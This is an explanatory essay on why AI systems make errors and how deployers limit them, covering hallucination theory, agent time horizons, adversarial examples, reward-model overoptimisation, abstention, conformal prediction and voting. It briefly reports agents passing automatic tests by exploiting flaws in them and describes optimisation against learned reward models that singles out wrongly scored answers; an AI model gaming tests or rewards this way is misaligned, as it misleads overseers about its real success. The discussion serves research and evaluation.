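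A system that always stops and never gives a wrong yes or no must sometimes answer "I don't know" to a question that has a correct answer. One such question has the form "Does this program print 0 when its input is its own text?" Let P be a program that asks the system this question about whatever program it receives, then prints 1 if the system answers yes and 0 otherwise. When the question is about P itself, yes is wrong because it makes P print 1, and no is wrong because it makes P print 0. The system must therefore answer "I don't know". P then prints 0, so the correct answer was yes, as anyone could discover by running P on its own text.

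Imamura applies the same kind of reasoning to mathematics. No program that always stops can answer yes to every statement that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove and no to every statement they refute, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually answer correctly for every statement the axioms prove or refute, but it would run forever on the others. The limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because a program can settle every statement in it. Imamura stresses that the result doesn't show how often real models err or abstain.

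In another line of theory, the system can choose what to say. In "language generation in the limit", an algorithm receives more and more examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must keep producing valid strings that have not yet appeared as examples. Apart from the examples, it is given only a collection of sets that includes the unknown one. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any collection whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. This result covers the collection of all sets that computer programs can recognise.

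The early algorithm sometimes avoided errors by producing only a vanishing share of the valid strings. A later one covers at least half of them in the long run, which is the best guarantee possible because the other half may appear among the examples first. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that larger collections can be much harder. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which that is the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve in the long run. These results don't limit how many errors an algorithm makes before it reaches its long-run rate. They also involve no questions from users, so the algorithms have more freedom than a chatbot, whose users choose the subject.

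### What "inevitable" assumes

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. This refutes the claim that every language model must state falsehoods, but it assumes that abstaining isn't an error and that the system need not answer any particular share of questions. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can determine the answers to some real questions.

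The lower bound for base models is consistent with this because it applies only to calibrated models that imitate their training text, and a model that abstains more often than the text does is no longer calibrated in that sense. False statements are therefore inevitable for base models that must deal with facts that follow no pattern and are missing from their data, and for systems that must answer yes or no to every question about what programs do, but not for language models in general.

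*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) makes a claim that sounds broader but is about excess confidence rather than falsehood. The paper treats a model's internal components as bidders who each hold part of the relevant knowledge. Under certain conditions, such as when components disagree about the next word, their combined answer is more confident than their separate contributions justify. Karpowicz calls this excess confidence hallucination but notes that the answer may still be true, so the theorem doesn't show that any model must state falsehoods.

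Abstaining when uncertain also helps only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. OpenAI points out that recognizing uncertainty can be easy for a model that has learned very little. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some must estimate how likely each answer is to be right. In the SimpleQA experiment, about 13% to 37% of the answers the models still gave after the check were wrong, mostly because the model had made the same mistake twice or judged two different answers to be consistent. Asking a third time would not expose a mistake the model always makes, such as repeating a false date that appears on many websites.

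Even a model whose confidence is accurate can state falsehoods. If it answers only when it is 99% sure, and is right 99% of those times, one in a hundred of its answers is still false. To guarantee that none is, it would have to give only answers it can check against an error-free source, as the system with the database and the calculator does.

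## What small error rates add up to in use

If a model makes one error in every million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it makes 1,000 errors a day. The same rate looks harmless to any one user. Somebody who uses the model ten times a day for 50 years makes about 182,500 requests and has an 83% chance of never seeing an error.

### Testing for rare errors

Rates this low are also hard to verify. As in the papaya calculation, a model with an error rate of p has a probability of about exp(−np) of making no errors in n independent trials. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983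 article by the statistician Hanley. It warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

A model that makes no errors in a thousand trials could still have an error rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3 million errors a day at a billion uses a day. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without an error. A model that meets that standard may still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and to have a 95% chance it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. If checkers miss half of the errors, the test needs 6 million trials.

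Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the bound as a best guess at the rate in later decisions may backfire. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 1,000 clean trials is about 0.1%, a third of the bound. A hospital that plans with 0.3% might keep an older system with a known error rate of 0.2%, although the new one is probably better. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an expected rate of 0.05%. Because the estimate depends on the starting assumption, Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from whatever is known about the event.

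### Chains of steps

A single task can also contain many chances to fail. An agent, a language model that takes one action after another, might need 100 steps to finish a job. If every step must succeed, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so, the agent finishes the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish 99% of such jobs, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 10,000.

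The success rate depends on both assumptions. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the job succeeds 90% of the time. If the 1% of steps that fail are all in the 1% of jobs that the agent cannot do at all, 99% of jobs succeed without any repairs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple version to data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The length is the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes. Ord's model gives an agent a constant chance of failing in each of these human minutes, so its success rate on a task of length t is

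S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. But 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios fell below the prediction for other models too.

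Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from what a constant failure rate would predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* covers METR's original estimates, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of this. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but even the lowest value gives a ratio of 0.25 if the 80% horizon stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if the error stretched all the times equally, the ratio would not change. METR has also fixed a mistake in its statistical model. According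 to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), the mistake had raised recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, which is too little to explain a gap of more than threefold.

### Uneven tasks

The ratio would be low if some tasks were much harder for the agent than others of the same length. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but the half-life is 30 minutes for 40% of tasks and 18 hours for the rest. The average success rate is then

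0.4 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/1080)

with t in minutes. It reaches 80% at 28 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks pull the average below 80% early, and the easy ones then keep it above 50% for hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

Tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of them would have given the same result in all six runs.

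The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Over most of the rest of the range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 lies near the end of the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate would change the horizon greatly.

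### A failure rate that changes during the task

An agent's failure rate might instead fall as it works, perhaps because it corrects early mistakes. Kwa and colleagues noticed that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

Hamilton (2026) tested this idea by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

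where s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant; if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on; and if k is above 1, it rises. All the AI models had a k below 1. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found this convincing and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. Ord put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, so with the same 50% horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This still doesn't account for the 0.09 of Opus 4.5, whose k came out close to that of other models, to Ord's puzzlement.

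The withdrawal may have been premature, because a curve averaged over many tasks cannot show what happens within any one of them. In the example with two kinds of task, the failure rate within each task never changes. The overall success rate still falls more and more slowly, as if the agent were becoming more reliable, because the agent survives longer on the easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version for the kind of curve METR fits. Some mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

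Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a similar task twice as long. This is true of each task, so it is also true of the average, however much the tasks differ. If failures become rarer during a task, the single task must be more than twice as long to match the pair, and if they become more frequent, it must be less than twice as long.

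No model in METR's data had a multiple clearly above two, so there was no good evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. In the older of the two data releases, the multiple was clearly below two for all five of the strongest models, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. This suggests that failures become more frequent during a task, as they would if errors compounded. The newer release is less clear. The multiple was clearly below two for three of the five models that allowed the same comparison, but for none of the ten strongest models in a separate analysis that used only tasks real people had been timed on.

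The method assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task resemble a ten-minute task. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. The longer tasks may be harder for agents than the human times suggest. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

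More recent data from real work also don't fit a single constant rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so at a constant rate the agents would succeed on 46% squared, or 21%, but they succeeded on 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the estimate was 13%. This is at least partly because the tasks vary in difficulty, since the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code to run models.

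The choice of explanation makes an enormous difference for high success rates. Here are four curves for Opus 4.5, three of which match METR's original figures almost exactly:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Two kinds of task, each with a constant rate | 286 minutes | 28 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's type of curve | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
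| Weibull | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

None of the figures in the last column is a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. When Hamilton fitted METR's type of curve and the Weibull to all the data, the two curves gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time will therefore learn very little from its 50% horizon.

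### When conditions change

Even a precise success rate applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If half of a test consisted of monitoring training runs and half of writing code to run models, OpenAI's agents would succeed 52% of the time. In a job that was nine tenths writing code, they would succeed only 30% of the time. Likewise, 3 million trials without an error put an upper limit on the error rate only for the mix of cases in those trials.

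Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. Naam estimates from figures published by Google and OpenAI that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark give lengths 41 and 33 times greater. But some of this gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear success criteria that a program can check.

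Shai Ben-David, co-author of the papaya textbook, and colleagues published a general bound on the effect of changed conditions in 2010. For yes-or-no predictions by a model m,

R_new(m) ≤ R_old(m) + D + λ

Here R_old and R_new are the model's error rates before and after the change. D is the largest difference between how often two functions in the class disagree before the change and how often they disagree after it, taken over all pairs. λ is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that a single function in the class can achieve.

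To prove the bound, let c be the function that achieves λ. On a new case, m can be wrong only if c is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on new cases at most D more often than on old ones, and on an old case they can disagree only if at least one is wrong. Adding the probabilities of these events gives the bound.

D depends only on the inputs, so developers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers, but they can't estimate λ this way. Suppose the users of a spam filter used to report newsletters as spam but now want to read them. The emails look the same as before, so D is zero. But if newsletters make up 5% of the mail, every filter must be wrong about them either before or after the change, so λ is at least 5%.

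### Inputs chosen to cause errors

A low error rate on random inputs offers little protection against people who look for errors. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose we make noisy copies of it by adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, to each number. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, and that the boundary between its right and wrong answers is flat near the image.

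Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a copy across it, and this part also has a standard deviation of 1. A normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33 units from the image. The whole noise has a typical length of √150,528, or 388 units, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. If the direction to the boundary involves all the numbers equally, changing each by 0.006 units in the right direction is enough to reach it. Random noise almost never does this, because it changes the numbers in unrelated directions.

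Making errors on random noise ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. At an error rate of one in a million, the boundary is 4.75 units away. Anyone with access to the network's weights can look for the direction that leads to it by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels instead of the weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) drew this connection between errors in noise and deliberately altered images. Real boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result, applies to any shape. If 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33 units of an error. Ford and colleagues also trained classifiers on noisy images and measured the error rate around each test image. Most of the images still had many errors around them,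 so the problem was not confined to a few unusual pictures.

### Optimising against a learned score

Selecting for high scores can single out a model's errors even without an attacker. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to choose better answers or train a model to produce them. Any search for high scores will find good answers, but also bad ones that the reward model scores too highly.

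Suppose a program generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The quality of the answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each answer's score equals its quality, except that one answer in 1,000 scores 10 although its quality is average.

| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
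| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score would be right for 99.9% of answers checked at random. But when the program chooses from 10,000 answers, it almost always picks one that is scored wrongly, and the rising score doesn't show this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised against these, and checked the results with the gold standard. Its score first rose and then fell, both when they picked the best of many answers and when they used reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

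R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e, or about 2.7, times that distance, the gold score is back at its starting value and all the improvement has gone.

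Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The same formula fitted the share of comparisons that the trained model won, as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for the tendency to produce longer answers did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

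*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would be useful for predicting how much further one can safely optimise with more data. The paper uses "over-optimisation" only for the range in which true reward falls as the score rises, and tries to quantify how much this limits the performance that training can achieve.

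Agents can also pass automatic tests by exploiting flaws in them, which inflates the measured success rate. METR therefore searches its agents' runs for such cases and has several people review the suspicious ones before publishing a time horizon.

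## Deploying models that will make mistakes

People who deploy a model may be unable to lower its error rate, but they can choose which cases it decides and what happens to its answers. One option is abstention, in which the model answers only when it is likely enough to be right and refers other cases to a person.

### When a model should refer a case

A company might use a model to read the amounts on handwritten forms. Say that a wrong amount costs €50 to correct later, and that having a clerk read the form costs €1. If the model's best guess has a probability q of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 50(1 − q) euros, which is less than €1 only if q is above 98%. In general, if an error costs L and a referral costs r, the model should answer when

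q > 1 − r/L

and refer the case otherwise. This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C.-K. Chow's work of 1957.

The cost of a referral should include the errors of whoever takes over. If the clerk misreads 1% of the forms, the average cost of a referral rises by €0.50, and the threshold falls to 97%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost differ from case to case, which is useful when some forms take longer to read than others.

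Abstention can bring the error rate below the Bayes error, which is a limit only for predictors that must answer every case. The part-sorting machine with one sensor misclassifies 15.9% of parts at best. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.12, Chow's rule is to refer parts with readings between about −1 and 1. The machine then refers 48% of parts and misclassifies 4.4% of the rest, which reduces the average loss per part from 0.16 to 0.08.

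The rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers impossible in practice. Approximate probabilities are often enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If a referral counts as 0.2 of an error, the threshold is 80%, and the decision is the same whether q is 88% or 96%. Small mistakes about q near the threshold also add little expected loss. Answering a case with a true q of 79% has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for referring it. Abstention fails when the model is greatly overconfident.

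Overconfidence is a particular danger with unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection". A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, and a well-trained model will give both some probability. A numeral from a script that never appeared in training is novel, and the model may confidently classify it as a 7. Catching novel inputs requires a separate check of whether they resemble the training data.

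### Choosing the right cases to answer

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far real selective classifiers fall short of an ideal one. A selective classifier gives each case a confidence score, answers the cases with the highest scores, and abstains on the rest. The share it answers is its coverage, c. An ideal selective classifier would answer every case it gets right before any it gets wrong. If its accuracy on all cases is a, its accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. A model that is right on 90% of all cases would ideally make no errors at 80% coverage and be right on 94.7% of the cases it answers at 95% coverage.

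The "selective classification gap" is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. For the part-sorting machine at 52% coverage, it is 4.4 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + other

The noise term is the error rate of the best possible predictor on the cases the model answers. The approximation term is the model's additional error on those cases. The ranking term is how much more accurate the model would be if it answered the same number of cases but chose the ones it is most likely to get right. The sampling term accounts for the finite test set and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. The last term covers imperfect optimisation and changes in conditions after training.

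The five terms do not add up to the gap. On the answered cases, noise and approximation already make up the model's whole error rate, and the gap can't be larger than that because the ideal accuracy is at most 1. (This takes the approximation term as the paper describes it in words. The printed formula gives the maximum value of 1 for an input whose label is certainly 0 and which the model correctly labels 0.)

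The gap can be split exactly into just two terms, the ranking term and the shortfall that would remain with the best ranking the inputs allow. The shortfall is zero whenever the inputs determine whether the model is right, even if the model is often wrong. A weak model with an excellent confidence score can therefore have no gap. For the part-sorting machine, the whole gap is shortfall, because the reading contains nothing that would improve the ranking.

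The ranking term explains why recalibration barely reduces errors at a given coverage. Overconfident models are often repaired with a curve that converts their confidence into the actual frequency of being right. If the curve never changes the order of two cases, the 80% of cases with the highest confidence stay the same, and so do the errors among them. Recalibration still matters for Chow's rule because it shows the deployer where to put the threshold, which changes how many cases the model answers. If a form-reading model is right only 90% of the time when its confidence is 99%, recalibration will correctly send those forms to the clerk.

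Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all of the model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. With three or more possible answers, this can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. For example, if one case has scores of 2, 0 and 0 and another has scores of 3, 1.8 and −5, the model's confidence is 79% in the first and 77% in the second. Halving the scores changes these figures to 58% and 64%, so the model is now more confident in the second.

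Rabanser and Papernot tested these ideas mainly on images and on artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the stated confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases. Larger networks had smaller gaps. Accuracy at each coverage was lower on images that people had labelled inconsistently. The gap grew when the test images were corrupted or, for cancer detection, came from a different hospital.

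The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not cleanly separate the causes, since a larger network usually produces both better answers and a better ranking. But the experiments suggest a useful test for deployers. If a second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does, a better ranking is available.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

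A model can also give several possible answers instead of one or none. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the set of answers so that it contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method for practitioners.

For a model that reads digits, the deployer first collects, say, 500 labelled digits that the model did not see in training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct digit. The deployer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where n is the number of examples and α is the allowed error rate. With 500 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the cut-off is the 451st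 score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every digit to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The proof uses only symmetry. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. Ignoring ties, it is among the 451 lowest with probability 451/501, or 90.02%, and in that case the set contains the correct digit. The proof holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger, and if the model's scores are random noise, the sets are useless.

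The guarantee is an average in two respects. First, it averages over possible collections of 500 examples. The success rate for a single collection will usually lie between about 87% and 93%, based on the exact distribution given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). More examples narrow this range.

Second, it averages over cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using ranges with a 95% guarantee. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the guarantee would still hold even if the ranges were wrong for all of them and right for everyone else.

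Without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better. Barber and colleagues repeat an earlier proof that, if inputs such as age vary continuously, a guarantee for each individual case requires ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. They then consider a weaker requirement, 95% success in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges with a 99.5% overall success rate meet this requirement, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. These ranges are very wide, but they prove that essentially no narrower ranges can guarantee the same result.

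Deployers who know which groups matter can calibrate separately for each if they have enough examples. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 examples per group, and many more to be useful. If they don't know which groups matter, they can still measure how success varies between cases, which is the subject of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

If a model acts only when its set contains a single answer and refers the rest, the 90% guarantee does not carry over to the cases it decides, because the guarantee is for all cases together. Suppose a fifth of the sets contain all ten digits and the others contain one. The ten-digit sets always include the right answer, so the single answers need to be right only 87.5% of the time for the total to reach 90%.

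### Votes and shared errors

Redundancy is the standard engineering remedy for unreliable parts. If three models each err on 1% of cases, independently of one another, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

A majority vote is therefore wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and less often if models that err together give different wrong answers. But if half of each model's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong in the same way, the vote is wrong about 0.51% of the time, 17 times as often. Voting removes the separate errors but not the shared ones, just as averaging many answers from one model removes variance but not bias.

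Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

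Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong in the same way. The measure also leaves out how often two models err on the same question. Direct tests of voting avoid this second problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

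| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison slightly flatters the best model, which a deployer would have to identify beforehand. Still, independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on MNLI. Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes,

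k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A third of the sentence pairs were ones on which people disagreed strongly, so part of the shared "error" may be a shared reading of an ambiguous text.

The average correlation between pairs of models is not enough to predict how well a combination of them can perform. Three models could each err on half of all yes-or-no questions, with every pair erring together on a quarter, so that the correlation between any two is zero. If all three err together on a quarter of the questions and one at a time on the rest, the majority is wrong 25% of the time. If exactly two err on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, the majority is wrong 75%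 of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model is wrong on the same question, because no method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed there. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from a mathematics benchmark, or 5.2%, with a wide 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. This rate sets only an upper limit on the accuracy that selection could achieve. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, perfect selection among 15 models would have been right 96.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best single model, but programs trained to predict which model to trust gained almost none of that difference.

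### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work extremely well on the right task. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get every move right with GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model.

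They made a separate request for every move and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. To see why this is so effective, assume that each vote is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so the right answer wins with probability

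1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that errs on one step in 1,000 would make about 1,000 errors over the puzzle's million steps without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate per step to about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead, because each vote added to the lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer.

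Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to plan. It needed to know only the positions of the disks and the previous move. Exactly one next move was correct, so a program could compare votes by exact match. Errors were rare at nearly every step and mostly unrelated to one another. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning that led to repeated errors.

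A short program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably. This leaves open how many real tasks divide into such simple steps.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter task on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces trade places by sliding and jumping. With o4-mini, voting on single moves became unreliable beyond 11 pieces a side, a size that takes only 143 moves to solve. The model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Extra votes on those few moves make the wrong answer more likely to win, as they do on any question a model usually gets wrong, and one wrong move ruins the whole solution.

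Their remedy is to have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, which may expose a bad move. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side. The check cannot catch a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it, because the system accepts unanimous moves immediately. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so combining votes from a mix of models might help more here than it does on multiple-choice questions.

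### Checking answers

For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. The majority vote was right 14 percentage points less often. Someone who could recognise correct answers could have closed that whole gap. Recognising them is easy when checking an answer takes much less work than producing one. For example, factoring a large number may be infeasible, but multiplying the proposed factors to check them takes almost no time.

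A worse model needs a much better check on its outputs to keep errors rare among those accepted. If a model writes correct programs 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 1% of faulty ones, about 0.1% of the accepted programs are faulty. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time, the same tests accept 9 faulty programs for every 100 correct ones, so about 8% of the accepted programs are faulty.

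Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. A formal proof about a program, with every step checked by a computer, can cover all inputs, but only for the property somebody wrote down. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification.

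When no mechanical check exists, developers often use another language model to check the output. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because the judges accept wrong answers that they would also have given.

Human reviewers catch errors that models share, but they can rarely read everything. One shortcut is to send them only the cases on which several models disagree. The majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on 280 of 1,000 MNLI pairs. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, including 29 of those errors. Perfect reviewers who read every pair with any disagreement would have caught the other 251 errors, or 90%, but they would have had to read 681 pairs.

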